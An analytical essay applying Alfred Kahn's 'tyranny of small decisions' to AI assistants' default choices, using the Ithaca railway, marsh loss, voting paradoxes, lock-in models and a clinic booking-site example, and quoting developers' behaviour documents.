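# The tyranny of small decisions and the routine choices of AI systems

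## Kahn's argument and the routine choices of AI systems

The tyranny of small decisions occurs when many choices, each minor and reasonable on its own, add up to an outcome that the choosers would have rejected if asked about it as a single question. The American economist Alfred Kahn named the problem in *The tyranny of small decisions* (Kahn, 1966), which focused on consumers. AI systems raise the same problem. When assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions, write letters and build software, they settle many details that the user never mentioned, such as which source to cite, which product to list first, or which software library (a package of ready-made code) to install. Hardly any of these details matters alone. It is harder to say whether they matter together, and whether anyone ever gets to decide on the combined result.

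### The Ithaca railway

In the 1950s the Lehigh Valley Railroad ran passenger trains to Ithaca. They were the only transport that ran reliably in every season and all weather. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* recounts that they were also slow and uncomfortable, so on an ordinary day people who could go by car, bus or plane often did.

Each traveller decided one trip at a time, and on a clear June morning the plane was often the sensible way to get to New York. A single fare made no difference to the railway's survival, so no traveller had reason to take that survival into account. The bus company and the local airline carried the easy traffic in good weather and left the trains with the difficult days. Ticket revenue stopped covering the extra cost of running the service. The railway company then faced a much larger decision, which Kahn called "virtually all-or-nothing and once-and-for-all",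 about whether to keep passenger trains, and it gave them up. Futility Closet dates the closure to May 1959, when the railroad's flagship train, the Black Diamond, made its last run, but passengers went on using Ithaca's station until February 1961.

The commuters were dismayed, though none of them had acted foolishly. Their tickets paid only for individual trips, and they had no way to pay for the train to still be running the next February, which many people valued, including some who seldom rode. Someone who drives for eleven months and takes the train in a blizzard has the security of a working railway all year but pays only for that trip. The benefit she doesn't pay for is the train's *availability value*, which is what a person would pay to keep an option open, beyond what she pays when she uses it.

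Kahn wrote in *The Economics of Regulation* (1970–71) that whoever picks x over y also casts "a vote for eliminating the possibility thereafter of choosing y". Buyers do not notice that they are casting this vote, because each assumes that y will still be available. In his 1966 article, Kahn gave the example of a hundred customers who each choose x. The market responds with X, which equals 100x, but the same customers would not necessarily have voted for X. Kahn thought the consumer can fall victim to "the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty".

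Kahn claimed only that the purchases of the hundred cannot show that they would have voted for X, not that they would have voted against it. People would gladly have chosen many combined outcomes that nobody planned. Calling such an outcome a tyranny therefore requires further evidence about what the choosers wanted, and Kahn proposed a test for this.

### The pledge test

Suppose each person in the towns on the line had asked herself how much she would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If that amount was more than she actually spent on fares, the loss of the service was "to that extent" a market failure.

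In an invented example, a thousand travellers each spend $40 a year on tickets, so the railway takes in $40,000. It would save $50,000 a year by ending the passenger service, so it does. Each traveller would have pledged $60 a year to keep the service if asked. The pledges would have come to $60,000, more than the service cost, so the travellers have lost something they were willing to pay for in full. If the service cost $70,000 instead, the pledges would still exceed the fares, and Kahn's comparison would still show that the market failed to register what people valued. But closing the service would be the right decision, because even the full pledges could not have kept it going. Kahn's test therefore measures how much value the fares missed, but the railway's costs are also needed to tell whether that value was large enough to change the outcome.

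The evidence for Ithaca itself is thin. Kahn asked himself what he would have paid instead of collecting pledges, called this an "introspective experiment", and reported that his pledge would have exceeded his fares. This is one person's answer about himself, and people tend to overstate what they would pay when nobody will collect the money. The commuters' dismay is consistent with his answer, but expressing it was also free.

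A second part of the argument does not depend on pledges. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, an undated teaching summary of the 1966 article, stresses that small purchases change the choices people face later. As people moved to cars and planes, railways became unprofitable, found it harder to attract capital and good managers, and offered worse service. This made driving more attractive, and it could remain so even as the roads filled up, as long as train service worsened faster than traffic did. Later travellers were therefore comparing the car with a train service that earlier travellers' choices had already degraded. Their preference for the car was real, but it was partly a result of the shift to driving that it seemed to justify.

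The same summary applies the argument to a bigger case. It asks readers to imagine that 75 years ago a visitor from space had offered everyone a machine with the power of 200 horses, and had warned that the machines would bring 40,000 deaths a year, global warming, decaying inner cities, endless commuting and suburban sprawl. If people might have refused, then reaching the same outcome gradually was a tyranny of small decisions. The example is vivid, but the answer depends heavily on how the offer is worded. A visitor who mentioned ambulances, and farm families able to reach a town in twenty minutes, might have received a different answer.

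Kahn was not opposed to markets. *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917‐2010*, a memoir by Joskow and Noll, two economists who knew him, describes him as convinced that markets were imperfect and equally convinced that policies meant to improve them often made things worse. He later ran the federal agency that regulated American airlines. His argument implies that a large question can go unasked, but he did not claim that a government would answer it well.

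### Marshes and the Everglades

The idea was taken up most widely in ecology. Odum's two-page *BioScience* article, *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982), starts from the view that individuals and small groups should decide small matters within rules set by higher levels of government. In practice, he observed, a large decision is often made after the fact, through an accumulation of small ones, and the higher levels never consider the central question.

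Odum's main example was the coast of Connecticut and Massachusetts, which lost almost half of its marshland between 1950 and 1970. Nobody planned the loss, which happened as hundreds of owners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts. The Florida Everglades suffered in the same way as people kept adding drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami's drinking water. Together these projects reduced the flow of water into the national park, deepened its droughts and encouraged unnaturally hot fires, though no one had chosen those effects. Odum added that it was unclear how anyone could reverse the "decision". Environmental laws meant to make officials consider the total effect before they approve another project have had mixed results.

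The physical record here is much firmer than Kahn's, since anyone can measure the loss of a marsh. But the claim that the public would have chosen otherwise is conjecture. Odum wrote that the public would "probably" have supported preservation if asked, and he cited no poll or ballot. Lynne and Carriker (1980), in *Ecology and Economics*, reviewed a dispute from the time over what marshes were worth. One group, which included the ecologist Eugene Odum (not the William Odum of the 1982 article), had put the "life-support value" of an acre of marsh at nearly $82,000, by counting the energy that its plants capture and pricing that energy at the national ratio of output to energy use. Economists replied that this left out what people want and will pay for, and that marshes were probably worth fairly little by that measure. Since specialists could not agree on what an acre was worth, it is hard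 to be confident about what voters would have said.

Odum also altered the argument. In Ithaca, the people who stopped riding the train were the people who missed it. On the coast, the owner who filled in a marsh got a building plot, while the loss fell on fishermen, neighbours and birdwatchers. A marsh owner might have knowingly voted for the combined result of all the filling. The conditions under which small choices lead people to an outcome they themselves did not want are therefore narrower than Odum's examples suggest.

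### Defaults and collective procedures

Applying Kahn's argument to AI systems requires a few definitions. A *small decision* is a choice that has a negligible effect on its own and is made without regard to the sum of similar choices. The combined result of many small decisions is their *accumulated outcome*. A *routine AI choice* is a choice that an AI system makes during a task because the user left it open. A *default* is what the system does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has specified otherwise. For example, if an assistant uses the same calendar library whenever nobody names one, using that library is its default, and using it in one particular website is a routine AI choice.

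Some defaults are settings that a company picked, such as how long an assistant remembers what people tell it. Others arise without such a setting. An assistant may favour a library because it appeared often in the code the assistant learned from, possibly without anyone at the developer discussing it. Defaults of this second kind therefore look more like the Ithaca timetable than a policy.

A *collective procedure* is a process in which the people affected, or their representatives, decide a question as a group. Examples include votes, statutes, regulators' rules and citizens' assemblies (panels of residents, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue and recommend an answer). An opinion poll is not a collective procedure because it decides nothing. Even a thoughtful product meeting at an AI company is not one, because the users are not represented there.

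Researchers have long studied defaults under other headings. *Nudge*, the 2008 book by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, argued for using them deliberately, by enrolling people automatically in a good option and leaving them free to opt out, so that most end up better off. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) treats that programme as an earlier and smaller version of the problems that come with relying on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. The comparison is useful up to a point, but a nudge has a designer whom others can question about its purpose, and Kahn's travellers had no such person to question.

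### A booking site for a clinic

Suppose the owner of a small medical clinic types an ordinary request, "Build me a booking site for my clinic." She has specified only the purpose, so the assistant chooses everything else the site needs to work. The table gives a plausible set of choices and, for each, the question it would help settle if many clinics ended up with the same one.

| What the owner left open | What the assistant might pick | What the same pick would settle across many clinics |
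|---|---|---|
| Programming tools and database | A popular set of free tools | Which software projects keep enough users to survive |
| Where the site runs | A large cloud company | Which companies hold appointment records, and under which country's law |
| How patients identify themselves | Email address and password | Whether people without email can book for themselves |
| What the form asks | Date of birth, sex, reason for visit | How much people must disclose before they see anyone |
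| Language | The language of the request | Who needs a relative's help to make an appointment |
| Missed appointments | Card details in advance, with a fee | Whether a deposit becomes a normal condition of seeing a doctor |
| Order of the doctors | Earliest free slot first | Which doctors fill their lists |
| The telephone number | Small print at the foot of the page | Whether clinics go on answering the phone |

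Each of these choices is defensible, and the owner could change any of them with one more sentence. But she will probably try a test booking, see that it works and publish the site without changing them. The assistant has to choose some defaults, because asking her about everything would not help much. If she had to answer thirty questions about a booking form, she would be doing much of the work herself.

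The last row of the table comes closest to Kahn's Ithaca example. Most patients usually prefer to book online. If every new site steers them there, fewer of them call, and eventually a clinic manager looks at the cost of a receptionist and makes one large decision to close the phone line. A patient who is frightened, or whose symptoms don't fit the form, learns of this only afterwards. She might have paid a little each year to keep a receptionist answering calls, but she had no way to do so through appointment fees. Clinics could reach the same outcome without AI, and many were already moving that way. It is unclear how much the assistant's choice of online booking adds to that trend.

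Kahn's railway travellers made their own small decisions, knew the train existed, and noticed when it was gone. The clinic owner, by contrast, did not choose the database or the deposit and may never learn that there were alternatives. She cannot regret missing an option that nobody showed her, so she may never feel the dismay that alerted Kahn.

People also pay less attention to a tool the more they use it. *The Gravity of Optimization* (2026), an essay hosted by Columbia University's statistics department, describes how people test a new tool and argue about its failures, then stop asking questions as it becomes smoother. It defines "the gravity of optimization" as the tendency for "encoded objectives to become defaults we stop questioning". The essay includes no measurements, but experiments can test whether people leave an assistant's choices unchanged.

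### How many choices

The number of people using AI systems has grown quickly. ChatGPT had reached 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which also says people consult such systems for life advice and about money, job searches, work tasks, and medical and legal questions. At the end of July, BNN Bloomberg reported that OpenAI said it had more than 1 billion active users (*OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), of 29 September, puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion.

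Many requests leave little open, so the number of users is not the number of choices. But on the cautious assumption that each of those users left one choice open per week, the assistant would make 1.2 billion routine choices a week. If its picks favoured one option by one percentage point more than the users' own picks would have, that option would gain 12 million choices a week. No individual user could detect a lean of that size, and a shopkeeper or software volunteer who lost out would see only that demand was low.

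Some of these choices last longer than others. A booking site may run for ten years, while a phrase in a letter is finished with once the recipient has read it. The most relevant figures for the clinic are therefore the smaller ones in Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same September event. The article reports that more than 35 million people a week use ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office tasks and programming, and that 2.5 million businesses use the company's products in some form.

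Few writers have applied Kahn's phrase to the routine choices of AI systems. Safahi (2026), a veteran of the payments industry, makes a similar argument without naming Kahn in a blog essay, *The Default Is the Decision*. He argues that most people never change a setting, so whoever chooses an AI assistant's defaults makes policy for millions with no public debate. He adds that regulators of pensions and bank overdrafts learned long ago that being free to change a default is not the same as consenting to it. The essay rests on his experience with product teams and gives no data. It also assumes that a small team chose every default, which fits a memory setting better than a model's preference for a particular software library. Most of the evidence that bears on Kahn's argument comes from research on other questions. Computer scientists count how often a model names the same brand, psychologists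 study whether writers accept suggested text, and economists model what happens when many firms rely on one algorithm.

Kahn's argument applies to AI assistants only if four conditions hold. Assistants must lean the same way when a choice is open, people must keep what the assistant picked, the totals must move as a result, and the people affected must want a different outcome once they are asked about the total. Kahn settled this last condition by introspection, and Odum by conjecture. Any of the four could fail. If they all hold, choices too small for anyone to argue over can settle questions that no vote, law or public deliberation ever considered.

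## Theory: when small choices by many people produce an outcome none of them chose

Kahn's pledge test combines everything a person would pay into one sum. Separating the value of having the train available from the fares shows whether a closure that nobody chose leaves a town worse or better off.

### The arithmetic of a closed railway

Suppose the invented railway now serves a town of 1,000 residents who each spend $40 a year on tickets. The train costs $70,000 a year to run, so the company closes the line.

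Suppose each resident has an availability value of $60 a year on top of her fares, and her trips are worth what she pays for them. The service is then worth $100 a year to her and $100,000 to the town. Closing it saves the company a $30,000 deficit but costs residents $60,000 in availability value, a net loss to the town of $30,000 a year.

If the availability value is only $20, each resident would pledge $60 in all, as in the earlier example, and the town gains $10,000 a year from the closure. Nobody in the town chose the closure here either, and the company's accounts are the same in both cases.

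Let N be the number of residents, f what each spends on fares, a their average availability value, and C the yearly cost of the line. The company closes the line when Nf is less than C, and closing it wastes value when N(f + a) is more than C. Both hold when the cost per resident is between f and f + a. Here the cost per resident is $70 and each spends $40 on fares, so the company closes the line, and this wastes value if the average availability value is more than $30.

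A resident who values the train still has little reason to buy extra tickets. Suppose revenue nearly reaches $70,000 in a good year, and one more ticket has a one in a thousand chance of keeping the line open. With an availability value of $60, that ticket protects six cents of expected value for her and $60 for the town as a whole. If the ticket costs $4 and the bus suits her better that day, she takes the bus.

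The company could instead ask everyone for a $30 yearly subscription, which would leave each resident $30 better off than if they lost the train. But anyone who refuses to pay still has a train if the other 999 subscribe. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups usually need some compulsion to solve this problem, because each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) discusses Olson's argument alongside Elinor Ostrom's finding that people who deal with each other repeatedly and can talk often do cooperate. A town of a thousand might manage this, but users of the same AI system mostly never meet, so they are closer to Olson's case. A company can also reduce the problem by turning non-subscribers away on snowy days, because subscribers are then buying guaranteed access, much as they would buy insurance.

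Residents rarely place the same value on having a train. The table uses the same fares and costs, varies the availability values, and adds a town vote on a levy of $30 per resident, which would exactly cover the shortfall.

| Availability value | Worth of the service to the town | Effect of closing it | Vote on the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 for everyone | $100,000 | Loses $30,000 a year | Passes |
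| $20 for everyone | $60,000 | Saves $10,000 a year | Fails |
| $120 for 300 people, nothing for 700 | $76,000 | Loses $6,000 a year | Fails, 300 to 700 |
| $40 for 600 people, nothing for 400 | $64,000 | Saves $6,000 a year | Passes, 600 to 400 |

A vote gives everyone equal weight, while Kahn's pledge test adds up dollars. A vote can therefore close a line worth keeping if only a few people need it badly, or keep one that isn't worth its cost if many people want it mildly. But a poor resident who depends on the train can't pledge much for it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock suggested a partial solution in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Because voters decide many issues over time, they can trade votes, so the 300 who need the train could back somebody else's swimming pool in return for support on the levy.

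### Unchosen and unwanted outcomes

When everyone's availability value is $20, nobody chose the closure, but the residents would have agreed to it if they had seen the full figures. A group has *chosen* an outcome if it, or someone acting for it, picked that outcome over the alternatives. People *want* an outcome if they prefer it to the alternatives they could have had.

An outcome that nobody chose isn't necessarily a problem. For example, nobody chose the price of bread or the irregular verbs of English, and few people worry much about either. Deliberate choices can also produce unpopular outcomes, as when a government chooses to build a motorway that almost everyone living near it dislikes.

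People may accept an outcome and still object to how it came about. A resident who agrees that the train had to go may resent learning about it from a notice on the platform. She thinks the town should have had the chance to decide, and estimating the train's availability value does not address that objection. Kahn was concerned more narrowly with what the travellers lost by their own standards, and judging that loss requires knowing what they would have chosen as a group.

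### What a group would have chosen

The outcome of a vote can depend on how the question is asked. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) studies ballots on which people vote yes or no on several propositions and officials count each proposition separately. The winning combination of answers may be the one the fewest people voted for.

Three voters are enough to produce a combination of results that none of them voted for. If their ballots on three propositions are YYN, YNY and NYY (Y for yes, N for no), each proposition passes by two votes to one, and the result is YYY. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker show this in a draft version that uses political parties in place of yes and no.

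Whether this is bad depends on what the voters care about. If each wants as many propositions as possible to go her way, YYY is a decent compromise. Everyone wins on two out of three, and YYY would beat any of the three original ballots by two votes to one. But suppose the propositions are a swimming pool, a library and a bus service, and the town can afford any two but would have to cut its schools to pay for all three. Each voter asked for two and would rather have any two than all three. Counting the propositions separately gives the town all three, which nobody voted for or wants. When the propositions are counted separately, voters can't say that they want the pool only if the library isn't built.

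When people vote on several issues separately, the winning combination can be one that few of them chose. In November 1990, about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles county voted on 28 statewide propositions, including three environmental bond issues. The winning combination on the bonds was yes, no, yes. Fewer than 6% of voters had chosen it, which put it fifth of the eight possible combinations, while 26% had voted for all three bonds and 25% against all three. Brams and colleagues also found that no voter had backed the winning side on all 28 propositions, but this is weaker evidence, because with more than 268 million possible combinations it was almost bound to happen. Similarly, in 1993 the House of Representatives passed both the Clinton budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18% of members voted for both.

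A series of majority votes can also leave most voters on the losing side of most issues. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe noticed this in 1976, and *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) gives an example with five voters and three proposals. Two voters favour all three proposals, and each of the other three favours a different one. Every proposal passes by three to two, so each of those three voters loses on two of the three proposals.

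Voting on the whole question at once doesn't always help. In 1846 the US House considered money for a settlement with Mexico, and a proposed condition, the Wilmot Proviso, that would ban slavery in any land acquired. Brams and colleagues use the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of the 172 members' preferences, which implies that whichever option the House adopted, a majority would have preferred another. Members preferred the money with the ban to the money without it by 93 to 79, and doing nothing to the money with the ban by 107 to 65, but about three-quarters preferred the money without the ban to doing nothing.

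A group like that would have rejected any available outcome in favor of another. Kahn's charge of tyranny therefore has force only if someone names the alternative that people would have preferred and shows that they would still have preferred it when the other options were also available.

### Early choices and lock-in

Unlike votes in a ballot held on a set day, purchases come one after another, and earlier ones change what later buyers find on offer. The economist Brian Arthur first modelled this process in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. The model assumes *increasing returns*, meaning that a technology becomes more useful to each adopter as more people adopt it. This can happen because makers improve what sells, or because users benefit from using the same technology as others. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net,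 gives the example of track gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use the same one.

Suppose clinics are choosing between two booking systems, A and B. Before anyone has adopted either, city clinics score A at 10 for usefulness and B at 8, while rural clinics score A at 8 and B at 10. Each adoption raises that system's score by 0.1 for all later clinics. Clinics choose one at a time, in random order, and each takes the system it scores higher when it chooses.

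At first city clinics take A, rural clinics take B, and the lead moves up and down like a tally of coin tosses. But if A gets 21 clinics ahead, its extra users are worth 2.1 points, which outweighs a rural clinic's natural preference of 2 points for B. Every clinic after that takes A. The same happens in reverse if B gets 21 ahead. One side is certain to get 21 ahead eventually, after 441 clinics on average, so one system will take over the market. Which one depends on accidents, such as a broken computer that made a few clinics buy a month early.

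The winner need not be the better system. Suppose now that the clinics are all alike, that A starts at 10 and gains 0.1 per clinic, and that B starts at 8 and gains 0.3. The first clinic takes A, and so does every clinic after it. After a hundred clinics, A scores 20, but B would have scored 38 if they had all taken it. B is still worth only 8 to the next clinic, so a subsidy worth less than 12 points won't persuade it to switch, and the subsidy needed grows with each clinic that takes A. Arthur illustrated the policy lesson with road and rail freight. Once one dominates, small subsidies fail to revive the other, while large ones can swing the whole market and drive out the leader. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that people's guesses about what others will adopt later can make the lock-in worse.

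The model resembles Kahn's railway example in that none of the clinics behaves unreasonably. But it depends on assumptions that often fail. Some technologies become more expensive as they spread. Hydroelectric power does, because builders use the best dam sites first. When costs rise this way, competing technologies share the market. Arthur also assumed that nobody owns the technologies. A company that owned B could give it to the first ten clinics and gain a permanent lead.

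Historical proof of harm is also hard to find. Arthur's best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard, whose letters Christopher Sholes arranged in 1873 to stop typewriter bars jamming. Arthur cited a report that a rival layout of 1932 was 35% faster, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence for its superiority. According to a sceptical account of the theory on the legal site FindLaw, lock-in is a problem only if it shuts out something better. For example, a town where everyone drives on the left is locked in, but driving on the right would be no better.

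### Whether fair deals add up to a fair result

Kahn and Arthur both measured the loss by what the choosers themselves would have preferred. The philosopher John Rawls raised a worry that can remain even when everyone is content with the deals they made. In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978), he focuses on the *basic structure* of society, meaning the way major institutions such as the constitution, property law, the economy and the family fit together and divide the advantages of cooperation.

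Rawls argued that people can start from fair conditions, make only free and fair agreements, and still end up with unfair conditions. Over the years, their agreements combine with luck and inheritance to concentrate property, until newcomers have so little bargaining power that their own agreements are no longer fair. Rules for individual conduct can't prevent this, because a person signing a lease can't know how it will combine with everyone else's. Rawls gave the task to institutions. Taxes on income and inheritance, for example, can correct the concentration of property over time and leave people free to make their own agreements.

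In an invented valley, a hundred farmers each own a share of the only river. Over forty years, ninety-nine of them sell their shares, one by one, to the same neighbour at a good price. Nobody cheats or threatens anyone. The children of the ninety-nine then have to pay whatever the neighbour charges for water, though no single sale put them in that position.

Robert Nozick had already defended the opposite view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which Rawls used for his account of the libertarian position. For Nozick, a distribution of property is just if people acquired their holdings justly and passed them on voluntarily. He imagined a society that begins with whatever distribution the reader thinks fairest. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick asked how this result could be unjust if the starting point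 was just and everyone paid gladly. He argued that a government that wanted to preserve the original distribution would have to keep stopping people from doing what they liked with their own money.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that the fans had thought about the game but not about what it would mean to live alongside someone with so much more power than they had. This is Kahn's argument applied to wealth. It doesn't refute Nozick, who held that a voluntary transfer is valid whether or not the giver has considered the sum of all such transfers. But Nozick also thought that nobody may gain control of all the drinkable water in a desert, even through purchases, and charge what they like, so he would probably have objected to the end of the story in the valley too. Nozick and Rawls disagree about how bad an accumulated outcome has to be before anyone may correct it, and Nozick's threshold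 is much higher.

### The case for small decisions

Deciding things in small pieces also has advantages. The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended it in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Officials, he wrote, compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, and adjust. They cannot follow the theoretical ideal of listing every goal and every policy, working out the consequences and picking the best, because nobody knows enough and people disagree about the goals. With small changes, mistakes stay small, and people who would never agree on a philosophy can often agree on the next step.

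Lindblom's method works when somebody notices a mistake and the next step can undo it. A clinic that moves to online booking for a month can bring back phone booking if patients complain, but a town can't easily bring back its trains once the railway has sold its locomotives. The method also relies on people with different interests watching for harms that others overlook, so it works badly when those who lose don't know that anyone made a choice.

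The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a tin mine fails or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing the cause. Together they respond to facts that no committee could have collected in time. Hayek described many useful institutions, including language and money, as products of human action that nobody designed. Anyone who treats the lack of a design as a defect has to explain why these institutions work so well.

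Prices carry information only about things people can buy, though, and people in Ithaca could not buy the availability of the train. Hayek's followers can answer that a planner doesn't know what that availability is worth either. Residents who expect somebody else to pay may say it is worth $60 to them when it is worth only $20, and in the invented town that overstatement would be enough to keep open a line that ought to close.

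Group decisions also take time. Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of their 1962 book, compare two costs. One is the effort of reaching agreement, which is lowest if a single person decides everything. The other is the harm people suffer from decisions they would have opposed, which is lowest if everyone has a veto. A sensible rule keeps the sum of the two low. If a thousand residents each spend an hour on the train question, and an hour is worth $15, the vote costs $15,000. That is worth paying to prevent a loss of $30,000 every year, but if closure would lose $6,000 a year, the vote takes two and a half years to pay for itself, provided the town gets the answer right. Few choices in a clinic's booking form would justify a meeting.

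Governments also make mistakes. Wolf (1978), in *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"*, accepted that markets fail in the ways that matter here, including when benefits reach people who don't pay for them and when there are increasing returns. But he held that a case for intervention must both show that the market fails and compare that failure with the likely failures of whatever would replace it. A company gets its revenue from customers, while a public agency is funded mostly by taxes or donations, and nothing guarantees that the people in charge of either will bear the full costs of their decisions.

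Kahn's problem can then reappear in public decisions. Suppose the town sets up a transport board, which keeps the train running by charging each resident a $30 annual levy when having the train available is worth only $20 a year to them. Each loses $10 a year, which is too little for anyone to spend an evening at a meeting over, and the board's staff have jobs to protect. The small losses add up to $10,000 a year in waste, much as small savings might have added up to the loss of a worthwhile train.

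### Four conditions

Together, these arguments imply that small decisions are a serious problem only in the fairly narrow set of cases where four conditions hold at once.

1. **There is a threshold, or a loss that is hard to reverse.** If the train could start again within a month of people missing it, Lindblom's method of trying and adjusting would be enough.
2. **No single choice matters.** A factory that bought half of the tickets would know that its decision could close the line, and would talk to the railway before switching to lorries.
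3. **The total loss is greater than the total gain.** The town with an availability value of $20 fails this condition. Odum's marshes may or may not meet it, since specialists disagreed about their value.
4. **No body looks at the total.** Once a council or regulator weighs the whole question, it has made a large decision, which may still be a bad one for the reasons that Wolf gave.

Rawls's worry needs a different version of the third condition, because an outcome can be unfair even when the gains are larger than the losses. The conditions at the end of the previous section concern whether AI systems' routine choices change the totals at all, while these four concern whether the change does harm that nobody is in a position to catch. In the clinic example, closing the telephone line is a threshold, because the clinic lets its receptionists go and no single online booking decides the matter.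 It is much less clear whether patients lose more than clinics save. In a country where a health authority sets rules on how patients must be able to reach a doctor, somebody may already be looking at the total.

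## Theory: what changes when one model makes the choices

Kahn's commuters each had their own reasons for choosing how to travel. One might fly because the morning was clear, and another might drive because her sister had a spare seat. When thousands of clinic owners ask the same assistant for a booking site, copies of one model make the choices the owners left open, and all the copies have the same tendencies.

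### One lean in every copy

If 100,000 clinic owners each decide whether to charge a deposit for appointments, and each has a 30% chance of doing so, about 30,000 will charge one. The owners' quirks mostly cancel out, so the total will almost certainly be within a few hundred of that figure.

If one assistant decides for all of them, its copies can still give different answers, because the software picks each word partly at random, using probabilities that the model computes. The assistant might add a deposit to 70% of the sites. The random picks cancel out, as the owners' quirks did, but the 70% doesn't, because it is the same in every copy. If training had gone a little differently and produced 20%, 50,000 fewer clinics would charge a deposit. The total depends on one number, and probably nobody at the developer was thinking about clinic deposits when training produced it.

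Separate owners also know different things. An owner in a poor district may know that a deposit would keep her patients away. The assistant can't consider this unless she mentions it, so the local knowledge that Hayek valued in markets may never affect the decision.

### Who made the decision

The 70,000 deposits can be seen as small decisions by owners who accepted the default. Each owner sees only her own site, and changing it moves the total by one. Moving the total much further would take thousands of owners acting together, which is again Olson's collective action problem.

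Another way to describe this is that the developer made one large decision without treating it as one. A decision that moves 50,000 clinics is not small as defined earlier, but as with small decisions, nobody considered the total effect. The developer's position is closer to the railway company's than to the commuters', except that the railway knew it was closing a line, while a developer can have a policy on clinic deposits without knowing it. The developer can change that policy by retraining the model or adding an instruction to every conversation, so nobody has to organise thousands of people. But the clinic owners and their patients have no vote on what the developer does.

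Research on how developers work gives some support to this second description. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 80 papers on why equally accurate models behave differently, and sorted developers' choices by how much thought goes into them. Developers know the effects of *intentional* choices but can't predict those of *arbitrary* ones, such as the starting number for a random process. They make *conventional* choices because everyone else does, because it is convenient or because they lack an alternative, as when they use a popular model without checking whether it suits the task. The paper argues that conventional choices make different developers' models behave alike. If so, several companies could give clinics the same deposit without any of them having decided to, and no single company would see the total.

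Which description fits better depends on what would change the total. If owners nearly always keep what the assistant picked, the developer's number determines the total. If nine in ten replaced it with their own choice, the same shift from 20% to 70% would move only 5,000 clinics, and the owners would be making the choice. Experiments on whether people keep an AI's choices therefore bear on both who is responsible and how large the effect is.

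The parties also differ in what they can see and change.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic owner | Her own site | Her own site |
| Business that builds a product on the model | Its own customers' use | The default for its customers, within the developer's rules |
| Developer | Patterns across many conversations | The default for everyone who uses its service |
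| Patients | Fees at the clinics they visit | Nothing in the model |
| Health authority | Whatever clinics report or patients complain about | The rules on what clinics may charge |

The developer can see more than anyone else, but it still misses a lot. It could count how often its assistant includes a deposit, but it has no record of the patients who saw the fee and stayed home, and it doesn't know how many owners would have charged one anyway. If it publishes its model for anyone to download, it can't even count the deposits, and it can't change the default in copies people already have.

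### What developers say about policies

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document Anthropic uses to train its assistant Claude, asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. The senders would have a wide range of motives, so Anthropic treats the way Claude answers them as a policy that covers the whole group. For example, most people who ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed are curious or want to stay safe, and the answer is easy to find, so Claude should probably give it. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

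This exercise is designed to catch misuse, where a reply to one person can do harm. Kahn's problem is harder to detect this way because each reply is harmless and only the total does damage. If deposits reduce missed appointments, advising a clinic owner to charge one may be the best answer for each of 1,000 owners, and imagining all of them doesn't change that answer. To see the loss, one has to imagine the patients in a town where every clinic charges a deposit.

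Anthropic does consider combined effects in other parts of the document. It warns that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards Claude's own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and it wants Claude to avoid "a homogenization of views". It also warns that errors can repeat across conversations and become harder to correct. These passages concern opinions and mistakes, so they don't cover a choice like the clinic deposit. For ordinary defaults, Anthropic uses a narrower test, which is whether the default is the best behaviour in its context when Claude knows nothing more.

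Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgment than for what a user explicitly requests, which would cover an unrequested deposit. Anthropic also lists asking too many clarifying questions on a simple task as one way Claude can fail, and a model that asks fewer questions decides more of the details itself.

Anthropic also writes more specific guidelines, for example on good coding practices. It ranks them above general helpfulness partly because it can see patterns across many interactions that "individual conversations may not reveal". By its own account, then, the company can see the overall pattern of choices, which Kahn's travellers could not. It expects most of these guidelines to look fairly mundane to outsiders, and says it may use some mainly in training without publishing them widely. But a company would use this kind of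 mundane coding guidance to settle which database a clinic gets.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI intends it to cover how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom across the very broad range of questions people ask every day. A rule in such a document is a policy from the start, because it applies to every conversation of its kind. But no document could cover every software library or form field.

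Publishing these documents helps outsiders somewhat. Anthropic says in its post *Claude's new constitution* that publication lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours the company intended. The legal scholar Yuval Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if Anthropic thought the text was inaccessible to the public, it should have written a more suitable version for them. Even a very readable version would describe only what the company wants, so a health official could read all of it without learning that 70% of new booking sites charge a deposit.

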